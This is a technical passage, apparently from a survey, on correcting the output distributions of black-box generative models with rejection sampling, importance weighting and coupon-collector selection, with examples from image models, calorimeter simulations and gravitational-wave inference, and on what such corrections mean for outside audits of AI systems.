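Verine and colleagues also show that each of these measures falls by at least a fraction (K − 1)/M, until it reaches zero. For K = 1.58 and M = 2, this bound guarantees a reduction of 29%, while the actual reduction in total variation is 58%. In the second half of their work, they train the generator with the rejection step in place, which the provider can do but an outside auditor cannot.

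### Weighting and resampling

Rejection is wasteful if the auditor only needs averages. Importance weighting keeps every output and counts it r(y) times:

estimated average of h = (1/n) Σ r(yᵢ) h(yᵢ).

Suppose A, B and C are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The generator's unweighted average is 1.5. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.83 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 1.7, which is the target's average.

The standard measure of the precision lost by weighting is the effective sample size, n/(1 + chi-square divergence). With a divergence of 0.117, 1,000 weighted outputs are about as informative as 900 direct draws from the target, while rejection would leave only 500. However, Diefenbacher, Eren and colleagues (2020) show in *DCTRGAN* that the loss is greater for quantities that rely on outputs with large weights. By their formula, estimating the share of C takes 1.8 times as many weighted outputs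 as direct draws, nearly as many as rejection needs.

When the ratio comes from a classifier, the weights are only estimates. In *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, Grover, Song and colleagues (2019) applied such weights to two generators of small images. They measured the result with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of real and generated images; lower scores are better. Real images scored 5.2. Weighting lowered one generator's score from 20.4 to 17.3 and the other's from 58.7 to 55.8, closing about 20% and 5% of the gap to real images. It helped more in predicting how well a control policy would perform in a simulated environment, where it halved the error.

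Grover and colleagues also describe ways to stabilise the weights. The auditor can divide them by their sum, raise them to a power below 1, or set a minimum weight. Dividing by the sum worked best in their experiments. It also lets the auditor use the method when the target is known only up to a constant.

When someone needs a single output instead of a weighted sample, the auditor can use sampling-importance-resampling, which requests T outputs and returns one of them, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. This method needs no bound M, but its result is exact only in the limit of large T. The table compares the methods on the three-outcome example.

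| Method | Calls per returned output | Shares of A, B and C | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Rejection with M′ = 1.5 | 1.58 | 0.526, 0.316, 0.158 | 0.042 |
| Resampling, T = 2 | 2 | 0.559, 0.306, 0.135 | 0.065 |
| Rejection with M = 2 | 2 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0 |
| Resampling, T = 10 | 10 | 0.514, 0.303, 0.183 | 0.017 |

An auditor who knows a usable bound should therefore prefer rejection. Resampling, however, uses a fixed number of calls, while rejection sometimes needs many attempts to return one output.

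### Rejection for image models

Researchers began using rejection to improve GAN images in 2018. Developers normally discard a GAN's discriminator after training, but *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) used it to estimate the density ratio, and took the largest ratio among 10,000 generated images as the estimate of M.

Exact rejection was impractical because on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, 98.9% of the generated images had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of acceptance. Azadi and colleagues therefore added a constant to the acceptance formula to raise every image's chance. The chances were then no longer proportional to the ratio, so the kept images would not have followed the target exactly even with a perfect discriminator.

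The corrected images still scored better. The Inception Score, which rewards recognisable images spread across many categories, rose from 62.4 to 76.1. The FID improved less, from 14.8 to 13.6 (the abstract gives 13.75). The rejected images were harder to classify than the accepted ones, which suggests that much of the gain came from removing bad images.

Later methods for GANs replaced simple rejection with a Markov chain or a search through the generator's internal inputs. Verine and colleagues describe such methods as computationally intensive and less efficient when time is limited.

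Diffusion models turn noise into an image in many small steps, so rejecting a finished image would waste all of those steps. *Diffusion Rejection Sampling* (Na, Kim and colleagues, 2024) instead applies the test at each step, using a discriminator that works at any noise level. When the test rejects an image, the program adds some noise back and tries again from there, so it rarely has to start over. The exact bound at each step is intractable, so the method uses a percentile of observed ratios, which truncates the largest ratios. It set a new record on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

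An outside auditor can use the 2018 method by training a separate classifier on finished images. The diffusion method requires access to the intermediate steps, which a black-box service doesn't provide.

### Filters that keep only good samples

Discarding every output whose ratio falls below some threshold is simpler, but Azadi and colleagues explain that it fails because outputs that the generator produces too often should still appear sometimes. In the three-outcome example, keeping only outputs with a ratio of at least 1 eliminates A and raises the distance from the target from 0.1 to 0.5.

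Filters for quality have the same weakness. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a "model audit" that scores each generated sample and discards those that look unrealistic or copied from the training data. A sample counts as realistic if it falls within the most typical part (say, 90%) of the real data. The paper demonstrates the audit on synthetic records of COVID-19 patients.

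Such a filter makes the remaining samples more typical, but it can move the distribution further from the target. If the auditor of the three-outcome generator keeps only samples in the most typical 80% of the target, which is A and B, the shares become 67%, 33% and 0%, and the distance doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Alaa and colleagues prove that, for a perfect generator, exactly 90% of the samples fall within the most typical 90% of the real data. A filter that raises this figure to 100% removes the unusual cases that a faithful sample should contain, which in patient records may be the ones a researcher most needs.

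A filter does no harm if it removes only outputs outside the target's support, such as malformed answers, which rejection sampling would discard too.

### Why not sample the target directly?

An auditor who knows f may not need to correct the generator. For the three-outcome target, the auditor can draw a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and return A if it is below 0.5, B if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and C otherwise. Unlike rejection from a black-box generator, this requires no calls to the generator, no discarded samples and no estimate of g. Coins and dice are still useful for studying correction, and Xiao and colleagues even prompt the language model to decide which proposed flips to keep. But a random number generator is the better choice for anyone who just needs fair flips.

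The objection is weaker when the auditor can compute a density but cannot practically draw from it, as often happens in Bayesian statistics. Any method then needs a source of candidates, and a generator that is already close to the target can supply good ones. Markov chain methods are the usual alternative, but their successive draws depend on each other.

A target may also cover only one attribute of the output, such as the letter of the correct answer to an exam question. Drawing a letter from A to D at random is easy, but it doesn't produce a question whose correct answer has that letter, so the auditor has to select from the generator's own questions.

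The third case is a target that takes a lot of computation to sample. Correction is worthwhile if generating the extra samples and estimating the ratio takes less computation than sampling the target directly. Particle physics has a well-documented example.

### Calorimeter showers

A calorimeter is a detector that stops a particle and measures the energy of the resulting cascade, or shower. Physicists simulate showers with Geant4, which is accurate but slow, so many groups have trained neural networks as fast substitutes. The input x is the incoming particle and its energy, and the output y is the energy in each cell of the detector. The target is Geant4's distribution, which physicists can sample but can't write down as a formula.

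Diefenbacher and colleagues corrected a generator that is tens of thousands of times faster than Geant4. They simulated 50 GeV photons in a detector of 30 × 30 × 30 cells. They then trained two classifiers to tell generated showers from Geant4 showers. One used 33 summary features, such as the total energy and the energy in each layer, and the other used all 27,000 cells. They weighted the showers instead of rejecting any, because physicists mostly need histograms and averages.

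The table shows the results for the number of cells that registered any energy. The last column is the square of the reported increase in statistical uncertainty.

| Classifier | Reduction in histogram distance | Increase in uncertainty | Generated showers worth one Geant4 shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 features | about 20 times | 3.6 times | about 13 |
| All cells | about 5 times | 1.2 times | about 1.4 |

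If the generator is 10,000 times faster than Geant4, it reaches the same statistical precision in less than 1/700 of the computing time, even with 13 generated showers for each Geant4 shower. This doesn't include training. The classifier for all cells used 177,000 Geant4 showers, so the method saves time only if the experiment needs many more than that.

The improvement was smaller for most other quantities. Across all the histograms, weighting typically cut the distance from Geant4 by a little more than half. It also improved the sideways spread of energy in each layer, which was not an input to the classifier with 33 features.

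Diefenbacher and colleagues stopped training the classifier for all cells after a single pass through the data and capped the weights at 5, because the generated showers contained artefacts that a fully trained classifier would have learned to recognise instead of the physics. *CaloFlow* (2021) points out that perfect accuracy would have made the weights useless. If the ratio is otherwise right, capping makes the corrected distribution proportional to min(f, 5g), as a bound that is too low would. But a classifier that needs these limits doesn't estimate the true ratio, so the better histograms don't show that the full distribution over 27,000 cells is right.

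Better generators make this less of a problem. Das, Favaro and colleagues (2023) write in *How to Understand Limitations of Generative Networks* that generators of simple collision events are typically accurate to between 1% and 10%, while classifiers can learn the density ratio to about 0.1%. They used the weights to find which showers a newer generator got wrong. For photons, it produced too few showers that stopped before the last of three layers, and too many with a single active cell in that layer. The energy in these showers was close to the noise they had added during training, which probably blurred the difference between a faint signal and none.

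The generator also produced too few photon showers that began late in the detector. Some real showers do begin late, because a photon can travel some distance before it converts into an electron and a positron and starts a shower. For pions, whose showers are more complicated, almost every region needed correction.

The weights have to be examined on both the generated and the Geant4 showers. Showers that the generator overproduces are easiest to find in the generated sample, where they have small weights. A kind of shower that the generator never produces can appear only in the Geant4 sample, where it has a very large weight, and reweighting the generated showers cannot restore it. *CaloDREAM* (2024) uses the same check on a later generator.

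Recent models still make systematic errors. *A First Full Physics Benchmark for Highly Granular Calorimeter Surrogates* (2025) reports that generated showers start slightly too early and leave too little energy in the later layers. This happens because the training data came from an idealised detector without gaps or inactive material. A classifier trained on the same data couldn't correct the error, because its target would be wrong too. It would need to be trained on showers from a simulation of the full detector.

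Physicists also correct Geant4 itself, with recorded data as the target. Direct sampling is then impossible, because nobody can draw more real events than the detector has recorded. The simulated and real particles also have different momenta and directions, so a classifier trained on everything would mix differences in the inputs with errors in the showers. *Calibration of electromagnetic shower features in the CMS calorimeter with machine-learning techniques* (2026) separates the two in stages. A first classifier sees only the inputs and supplies weights that make them match. A second one then compares the showers, and its weights approximate the conditional ratio:

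f(y|x)/g(y|x) = [joint ratio for (x, y)] / [ratio for x alone].

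## How estimation error, missing outputs and cost limit the correction

Real audits rarely meet the conditions for exact rejection. The ratio is usually an estimate, some outputs may be missing, and one kept output can take thousands of calls. The generator can also change after the auditor measures it.

### Errors in the acceptance probabilities

Let A(y) = r(y)/M be the correct probability of keeping y, and suppose the auditor uses A(y) + e(y) instead, where the error e(y) is at most c in either direction. Xiao and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the kept outputs and the target is then at most

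Mc/(1 − Mc),

as long as Mc is below 1. Their main proof covers two outcomes, and an appendix extends it to other discrete distributions. In fact the argument works for any distribution. Let δ be the average of e(y) over the generator's draws, which is also at most c in size. The auditor keeps a share 1/M + δ of the outputs, so the kept outputs follow

h(y) = g(y)[A(y) + e(y)] / (1/M + δ).

Since g(y)A(y) = f(y)/M, subtracting the target leaves

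h(y) − f(y) = [g(y)e(y) − f(y)δ] / (1/M + δ).

When we sum the absolute values over all outputs, the terms with g contribute at most c, the terms with f contribute at most another c, and the denominator is at least 1/M − c. The distance is half the total, so it is at most c/(1/M − c) = Mc/(1 − Mc).

In the three-outcome example, M is 2 and the uncorrected samples are at a distance of 0.1. The bound guarantees an improvement only if 2c/(1 − 2c) is below 0.1, which requires c to be below about 0.045. A larger M magnifies the same error. With c = 0.01, the bound is 0.02 for M = 2 and 0.11 for M = 10, and it gives no guarantee for M = 100.

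The bound is pessimistic, though. Checking every combination of errors in the example shows that the correction can't do harm until c reaches about 0.104. If the auditor estimates the generator's shares from 1,000 calls, the typical error in B's acceptance probability is about 0.06. That is too large for the guarantee, but the corrected samples are only about 0.02 from the target on average. The worst case needs errors in opposite directions for A and B, whereas a poor estimate of C's share raises or lowers both probabilities together.

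Estimation gets harder the more the two distributions differ. *Bounds on Lp errors in density ratio estimation via f-divergence loss functions* (2024) shows that, under measures that give extra weight to large errors, the error of an estimated ratio can grow exponentially with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A generator with a large M is therefore likely to have a large c too. Some methods avoid estimating the generator's rates.

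### Outputs the generator rarely or never produces

An outcome with probability p never appears in n calls with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor needs about 3/p calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The table keeps C's target probability at 0.2 and lowers the generator's probability of producing C.

| Generator's share of C | Calls for a 95% chance of seeing C | Calls per kept output (M) |
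|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 200 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 2,000 |
| 0 | never | impossible |

Correcting for C requires an estimate of its share, p, which takes more than seeing C once. Getting the standard error down to 10% of p takes about 100/p calls, or 100,000 when p is 0.001.

If the generator never produces C, selecting among the As and Bs can't bring the distance below 0.2. The auditor can't tell from samples whether C never occurs or is just very rare. After 1,000 calls without a C, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the probability of C is below 0.003, which makes M at least 67 and possibly infinite.

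Block and Polyanskiy (2023) prove in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* that if the auditor knows only that the total variation distance is below some value, even a small one, no number of calls guarantees an accurate correction.

When the target imposes strict rules, the generator often produces few outputs that satisfy them. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) asked for outputs that obey a formal grammar and drew 500 samples for each benchmark, of which fewer than 1% were valid. If the target is the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs, the ratio is the same for every valid output, and M is above 100.

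### Cost in many dimensions

When an output consists of independent parts, its density ratio is the product of the ratios of the parts, so M multiplies too. Suppose the target is 100 flips of a coin with a 0.55 chance of heads, and the generator flips a fair coin. The ratio for each flip is at most 0.55/0.5 = 1.1, but

M = 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800.

Exact rejection keeps one string in 13,800, although each flip is at a distance of only 0.05 from its target.

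Only the string of 100 heads reaches this ratio, and the target produces it with probability of about 10⁻²⁶. The auditor pays almost the whole cost to get strings that will never come up. Accepting a small error with a lower bound avoids this. If the auditor makes K calls per kept output on average, the smallest possible distance from the target is the sum of f − Kg over all outputs where f is larger than Kg. For the coins, this gives:

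| Average calls per kept string | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.001 |
| 13,800 | 0 |

Block and Polyanskiy study how this cost depends on the gap between the distributions in general. They fix the number of calls n in advance and let the auditor return any one of the n outputs. Exact rejection needs about M × log(1/δ) calls to succeed with probability 1 − δ. For an error of at most ε in total variation, M can be infinite, and the number of calls is roughly

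(chi-square divergence)/ε or exp(Kullback-Leibler divergence/ε),

depending on which divergence the auditor can bound. Halving ε doubles the first number and squares the second.

They also prove that no selection rule does much better in the worst case, because choosing one of n outputs can't multiply any output's probability by more than n. Suppose an outcome has target probability 2ε, but the generator produces it with probability ε/n. Even the best rule can raise that probability only to ε, which leaves an error of ε.

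These formulas can be loose, as the coin example shows. The coins' chi-square divergence is 1.70. For an error of 0.01, the full formula, with its constants and logarithm, gives about 3,700 calls. The improved version of the method in *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation* (Flamich and Wells, 2024) gives about 660. Around 55 calls are enough, and no rule can succeed with fewer than 10. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.50, but exp(0.50/0.01) is about 5 × 10²¹, so an auditor who can bound only that divergence gets no useful guarantee.

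Flamich and Wells stress that the method's reduction in computation requires exact knowledge of both the density ratio and the divergence. An auditor with black-box access has neither. Extra calls also can't remove the error from a bound that is too low. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that, for language-model responses, more samples reduce the chance that the method accepts none, but the shortage of high-ratio responses remains. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) finds the same limit for a method that rejects partial outputs at each step of generation.

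### Separate samples for fitting, correcting and retesting

If an auditor fits the ratio and tests the correction on the same samples, the correction will nearly always appear to work. Suppose 50 calls to the three-outcome generator return 33 As, 15 Bs and 2 Cs. The estimated shares are 0.66, 0.30 and 0.04, and the estimated ratios are 0.76, 1 and 5. Applied to the same 50 outputs, rejection keeps on average five As, three Bs and two Cs, exactly the target proportions.

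This would happen with any generator, because dividing by the observed shares cancels them. New outputs show the real effect. The generator returns C 10% of the time, not the observed 4%, so the same rule produces shares of 0.36, 0.24 and 0.40. This doubles the distance from the target, from 0.1 to 0.2. Such a sampling error isn't rare, since 50 calls return two or fewer Cs about 11% of the time.

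A sound procedure uses new calls at each stage:

1. Fit. Estimate the ratio from one set of calls, choose M, and then fix the acceptance rule.
2. Correct. Apply the rule to new calls, and keep a record of the rejected outputs too.
3. Retest. Apply the same rule to a further set of calls and measure how far the kept outputs are from the target.

If the retest fails, the auditor has to fit again and draw a new retest sample, because reusing the old sample would gradually fit the rule to it. More attempts also raise the chance that a bad correction passes. If bad corrections pass half the time, at least one will pass in three attempts with probability 0.875.

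The retest can take more calls than the other stages. Suppose the auditor of the three-outcome generator uses 1,000 calls for fitting and about 400 more to get 200 corrected outputs. Retesting with a chi-square test takes about 1,540 kept outputs for a 95% chance of detecting a remaining distance of 0.05. At two calls per kept output, that is about another 3,100 calls.

For retesting the correction, a confidence interval for the remaining distance from the target is again more useful than a test of exact equality. After fitting on 1,000 calls, the corrected distribution is typically about 0.02 from the target, and an equality test with 1,540 kept outputs would reject it nearly 40% of the time.

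### When the generator changes after the audit

The estimated ratio describes the generator as it was when the ratio was fitted. Suppose the provider later fixes the three-outcome generator so that it follows the target, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and a user keeps applying the old rule. The kept outputs then have shares of 0.37, 0.27 and 0.36. Their distance from the target is 0.16, which is larger than the original generator's distance before correction.

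The acceptance rate can reveal some changes in the generator. If the generator moves to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the rate rises from 50% to 56%, and a test needs about 570 calls to detect this with power 0.8. But some changes don't affect the rate, such as a move to (0.54, 0.37, 0.09). A better check is to compare the counts of all outputs, including rejected ones, with the counts from the audit. This would detect the move to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with the same power after about 80 calls, if the auditor had measured the original shares accurately.

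Cen and Alur note that the EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. A change too small to trigger that rule, such as a different sampling setting, could still invalidate the ratio.

A provider may also treat the auditor differently from other users. The advantage Cen and Alur list for black-box audits, that the results show exactly how the system would behave in practice, holds only if auditors and users get the same system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that developers who know the tests can change a model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor can make this harder by disguising the requests as ordinary traffic and by continuing to test after the first audit.

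### What the generator's own density adds

If the provider reveals the probability g(y|x) of each output, an auditor who can compute the target does not have to estimate the ratio. Work in gravitational-wave astronomy shows how much this helps and which problems remain.

When two black holes merge, detectors on Earth record a faint signal, and astronomers want the probability distribution of the masses, distance and other properties that could have produced it. They can compute this target up to a constant, but conventional sampling is slow. In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) use a neural network called DINGO as the generator. Its input x is the detector data, and its output y is a set of source properties. The network also reports the density of each output, so each gets the weight

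w = (target density up to a constant)/(generator's density).

They measure the quality of the weighted samples by the sample efficiency, (Σw)²/(nΣw²), which is the effective sample size divided by n. Across 42 mergers, the median was 10.9% with one model of the signal and 4.4% with another. At 10.9%, the 100,000 outputs they drew for each merger are equivalent to about 10,900 direct draws from the target.

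Low efficiency can also expose failures. For one event, which may have been only noise, efficiency was 0.0% with one signal model and 0.1% with the other. For a stretch of data with a detector glitch and no signal, it was about 0.001%.

An exact ratio therefore removes the estimation error, but a poor match still lowers the efficiency. Narrower targets are harder to match. Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*, tested a newer network on simulated signals. The median efficiency was 26.9% with data from one detector, 6.8% with two and 3.3% with three, because each extra detector narrows the range of plausible sources. On 48 real events the median was 4.2%, against 1.4% for an older design on the 30 of those events it could analyse. They also report that the 2022 study made an error in the likelihood, which probably lowered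 its efficiencies.

Stronger signals also lower the efficiency. In *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA*, Spadaro, Gair and colleagues (2026) applied DINGO to simulated signals for a planned space-based detector. The median efficiency over 1,000 signals was about 22%. In three detailed examples, it was 50% for the weakest signal, 12% for one almost six times as strong, and lower still for the strongest.

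High efficiency doesn't prove that the generator covers the target. Suppose a generator produces A, B and C with probabilities (0.625, 0.375, 0), and the target is still (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The ratio of target to generator probability is 0.8 for both A and B, so all the weights are equal and the efficiency is 100%, even though the generator never produces C. An auditor who knows the full target would notice that the average weight is 0.8 instead of 1, but one who knows the target only up to a constant can't make that check. *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which reweights samples in 21 dimensions, therefore requires the generator to cover the target's support for its estimates to converge. Dax and colleagues make gaps less likely by training the network with a loss that becomes infinite if the network misses part of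 the target.

They also describe a method that needs only samples. The auditor trains a second model, whose density is easy to compute, on the generator's outputs and then draws from this copy instead. The ratio between the target density and the copy's density is exact, even if the copy imitates the generator badly. Starting from a million samples that a standard program had produced for one merger, the method reached an efficiency of 8.3%. It works for a moderate number of numerical properties, but the corrected samples come from the copy, so it doesn't help someone who needs the original generator's text or images. The copy is also likely to miss whatever the original samples missed.

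### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that serious audits need more than the queries that black-box access allows. They describe three other kinds of access: grey-box, which gives some internal information, such as output probabilities; white-box, which covers the weights and the ability to retrain the model; and "outside-the-box", which covers documents, training data and deployment details.

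Their main objection to black-box audits is that a system has too many possible inputs to test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and can miss unusual failures. An auditor limited to queries also can't distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of any filters around it, and learns little about how to repair a fault. An auditor with the weights can search for failures more efficiently, or retrain the model to reveal abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out.

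Cen and Alur agree that fuller access allows deeper audits, but argue that black-box access is often sufficient to test what a system does. They compare it to crash-testing a car without inspecting each component. Other kinds of access can be less useful for this, since two models with the same training data or the same architecture can behave very differently. They accept that auditors can't learn about a developer's intentions or practices from queries.

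Cen and Alur are right about the narrow question of whether outputs at a chosen input follow a known target. That question concerns only the outputs, and more access mainly reduces the work needed to answer it. If a model reasons before it answers, even an auditor with full access has to sample, but can do so on a fixed copy that the provider can't change or replace.

Casper and colleagues' objections apply to issues outside that question, such as prompts the auditor never thought to try. They also matter more for correction than for testing, because correction needs the density ratio.

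A limit on queries could also prevent a proper retest. Cen and Alur suggest that a cap might be appropriate, because unlimited queries could in theory let an auditor reconstruct the model. The fit, correction and retest above took about 4,500 calls for a single input with three outcomes, so a cap designed to protect trade secrets could be too low.

### Rerunning the generator on altered data

A provider, or an auditor with the training data, can correct some errors without rejecting any outputs. In *A Black-Box Debiasing Framework for Conditional Sampling*, Cui and Liu (2025) consider a generator that combines n data points from an unknown distribution with a new observation. The generator should sample from the distribution that Bayes' rule gives after the observation. Even if the data are unbiased, the result is biased on average because Bayes' rule isn't linear in the data.

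The simplest version of their method runs the generator twice:

1. Run it on the original data.
2. Draw n points from the data with replacement, and run it on this new dataset.
3. Combine the two output distributions as 2 × (first) − (second).

Resampling repeats the error caused by the limited data. If the first run is off by b/n on average, the second is off by about 2b/n, so subtracting the second result from twice the first cancels these errors. With three runs, each resampled from the one before, the weights are 3, −3 and 1. In general, k runs reduce the bias to order 1/nᵏ.

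One of Cui and Liu's experiments has two outcomes, and the correct probability of one of them is 0.749. With 100 data points, the first run's estimate would be about 0.0027 too low on average and the second's about 0.0054 too low, so doubling the first and subtracting the second leaves almost no bias. But for any single dataset, chance moves the answer by about 0.038, which is 14 times the first run's bias. Cui and Liu say the improvement holds on average over possible datasets, not for a particular dataset.

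"Black-box" here means the method doesn't look inside the generator. It still requires the training data and the ability to run the generator on a different version of that data, which an outside auditor of a commercial model rarely has. The method targets bias from limited data, so it wouldn't fix a generator that trained badly on plenty of data.

The negative weights work in averages, but nobody can draw a sample with a weight of −1. For a finite set of outcomes, Cui and Liu add an optional rejection step that returns single outputs from the combined distribution. They prove the reduction in bias for exact Bayesian samplers and for smooth samplers with finitely many outcomes. They expect it to hold for diffusion models too, but their experiments cover only a two-outcome case and a mixture of two Gaussians.

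## Correcting one attribute when the generator's rates are unknown

A target often specifies the distribution of only one attribute of the output. Someone who asks for 50 portraits of doctors may want young and old faces to be equally likely but have no preference about the lighting or background. Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*. An annotator, either a person or a program, assigns each output to one of k categories. The target gives category i a probability qᵢ, and the distribution of outputs within each category should stay the same as the generator's.

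Let the source rate pᵢ be the unknown frequency with which the generator produces category i. When correcting only one attribute, the density ratio is qᵢ/pᵢ for every output in category i, so the auditor needs only k numbers instead of a ratio for every possible portrait. The main method of Jiang and colleagues doesn't require even these k numbers. They measure its cost by the average number of calls to the generator, because calls cost money and the random numbers used for selection are almost free.

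### Drawing the categories first

The method is called the random demand coupon collector, after an old puzzle about how many packets a collector must buy to complete a set of coupons. To return m outputs, the auditor follows three steps:

1. Draw m categories from the target.
2. Call the generator and label each output, until there are enough outputs in every category drawn.
3. Fill each place with a randomly chosen output of the right category, using no output twice.

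Suppose the auditor of the three-outcome generator wants four outputs and draws the categories A, C, A, B from the target distribution. The auditor calls the generator until it has produced at least two As, one B and one C, then returns four of these outputs in the order A, C, A, B. If the generator rarely produces C, this takes more calls, but the returned categories don't change. They therefore follow the target exactly, provided the generator produces each category at some positive rate. The auditor selects outputs only by label, so within each category they keep the generator's own distribution.

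Unlike a fitted acceptance rule, this method keeps the categories right even if the provider changes the generator halfway through a request.

### The cost of not knowing the rates

For a single output, the auditor draws category i with probability qᵢ and then waits 1/pᵢ calls on average. In the three-outcome example, the cost is

0.5/0.6 + 0.3/0.3 + 0.2/0.1 = 3.83 calls.

Rejection with known rates takes an average of 2 calls per request, compared with 3.83 when the rates are unknown. More than half of the 3.83 comes from the one-fifth of requests that draw C, which need ten calls each on average.

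Jiang and colleagues prove that no exact method can do better for a single output without knowing the rates. Such a method must return C 20% of the time whatever the rates are. They show that, in runs that end in C, the average number of Cs seen must therefore equal C's source rate times the average number of calls. Those runs contain at least one C, so they take at least 1/0.1 = 10 calls on average. Applying the same argument to A and B gives a minimum average of 3.83 calls across all outputs. This limit does not apply to rejection because its acceptance probabilities are right for only one set of rates.

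Larger requests waste fewer calls per output, because the As and Bs that arrive while the auditor waits for a C can fill other places. A request for 100 outputs needs about 20 Cs, which take about 200 calls. By then the auditor also has about 120 As and 60 Bs, which is usually more than enough.

| Outputs requested | Calls per output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 3.37 |
| 10 | just under 2.5 |
| 100 | about 2.0 |

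Jiang and colleagues prove that the total calls needed to produce m outputs exceed the minimum possible by at most a constant multiple of √m, so the excess per output approaches zero as m grows.

Every exact method, including one that knows the rates, needs at least 2 calls per output on average here, because m outputs include an average of 0.2m Cs and the generator takes an average of 2m calls to produce that many. The less often the generator returns C, the higher this minimum. An exact method that doesn't know the rates also can't guarantee to finish within a fixed number of calls, since every call might return A.

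### Stopping early

An auditor who can accept a small error can stop sooner. Let α be the probability that the outputs collected so far could fill a fresh draw of m categories from the target. The auditor's best option with these outputs is to draw from the target restricted to the sequences they can fill. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of this restricted distribution from the target is −ln α, and the total variation distance is 1 − α. If the auditor wants one output and has seen only As and Bs, α is 0.8, the divergence is 0.22 and the distance is 0.2.

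Jiang and colleagues give two versions of this idea. One stops when −ln α falls below a chosen tolerance, and the other stops after a maximum number of calls. Both stop earlier if the original draw can be filled. Until it stops, each version keeps a provisional answer and sometimes replaces it when new sequences become possible, so that an answer with the right distribution is always available.

Early stopping doesn't help much with a single output. With a cap of ten calls in the three-outcome example, the auditor makes 3.1 calls on average and returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.551, 0.317 and 0.132. The distance from the target falls only from 0.1 to 0.068.

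The tolerance version works much better for large requests. Jiang and colleagues prove that, as m grows, the number of calls it needs per output approaches the minimum for any method that achieves the same divergence without knowing the rates. In the example, 1.5 calls per output are enough for shares of about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15. Truncated rejection gives the same shares with the same number of calls when the auditor knows the ratio, so for large requests, not knowing the rates adds almost no calls per output.

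The best rule depends on the measure of error. If the auditor instead limits total variation distance to ε, the rule that draws the fewest outputs from the generator for large requests is to return the first m outputs uncorrected with probability ε, and otherwise to run the full method. This meets the limit on average over requests, but some users receive an uncorrected batch.

Early stopping reduced the number of generator calls in a simulation with eight categories. The rarest category had a source rate of 0.03 and a target rate of 0.14, so exact correction needs at least 4.67 calls per output. Without correction, the divergence divided by the number of outputs was 0.19. For requests of 100, 500 and 1,000 outputs, both early-stopping versions brought this figure below 0.05 with 1.85 to 2.18 calls per output.

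### Rejection with estimated rates

An alternative is to estimate the source rates from a pilot sample and then use ordinary rejection sampling. Jiang and colleagues tried this on the same eight categories. They ran the pilot until the confidence intervals for all the rates were narrow enough, then made new calls to the generator for the rejection step.

| Outputs requested | Loosest pilot: calls per output | Divergence per output | Strictest pilot: calls per output |
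|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.88 | 0.057 | 242 |
| 500 | 4.32 | 0.077 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 4.24 | 0.081 | 28 |

The strictest pilot made the divergence negligible, but early stopping gave better results for the same number of calls at every size of request.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to rejection, because the rejection procedure threw away the pilot outputs, which the coupon collector would have used, and aimed for exact correction instead of truncating the ratio. A pilot also adds less overhead per output when the auditor uses it to correct more outputs. For a service that corrects a stable generator for months, estimated rates may therefore be good enough, and rejection can return each output as soon as it is accepted. For a single batch, or a generator that might change, the coupon collector is the better choice.

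### Portraits and group photographs

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on the image models Flux-2-dev, Qwen-Image-2512 and HiDream-O1-Image. The first task was to generate a professional headshot of someone working in medicine. The target was uniform over the 16 combinations of two genders, two age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. The language model GPT-5.5 labelled each image by its appearance. For each model and type of prompt, the researchers generated 1,000 images and simulated further calls by drawing from those images, so the results don't cover changes in the generator over time.

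The results for HiDream show how much the prompt matters:

| Prompt | Groups that appeared in 1,000 images |
|---|---|
| Plain request for a headshot | 3 of 16 |
| Request that the model pick one of the 16 groups at random | 5 of 16 |
| Separate prompts, each naming a randomly drawn group | 16 of 16 |

The plain prompt produced only young women, and the second prompt produced only women. When the prompt named the group, the label matched that group for 97.4% of the images.

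Choosing the prompt at random therefore removes most of the error here, and selection removes the rest. For requests of 50 images with a cap of 500 calls, the correction reduced the divergence per image to below 0.00015 for all three models. This took 5.14 calls per image for Flux and about 3.1 for the other two. A user who can tolerate a few per cent of mismatched images might reasonably skip the correction.

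Selection matters more when the model follows instructions badly. In the second task, each picture had to show three adults in a medical setting, in one of eight combinations of gender, age and race. Only 21.9% of HiDream's pictures matched the requested combination, but 62.4% showed one of the eight. The coupon collector can use all of that 62.4%, because it assigns each picture by its label, regardless of the request. With a cap of 1,000 calls for 50 pictures, it made about 12 calls per picture and left a divergence of 0.00036 per picture.

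Correcting Qwen took many more calls because it produced one of the eight combinations only once in 1,000 pictures. At that rate, exact correction needs at least 0.125/0.001 = 125 calls per picture.

### Why matching the proportions is not enough

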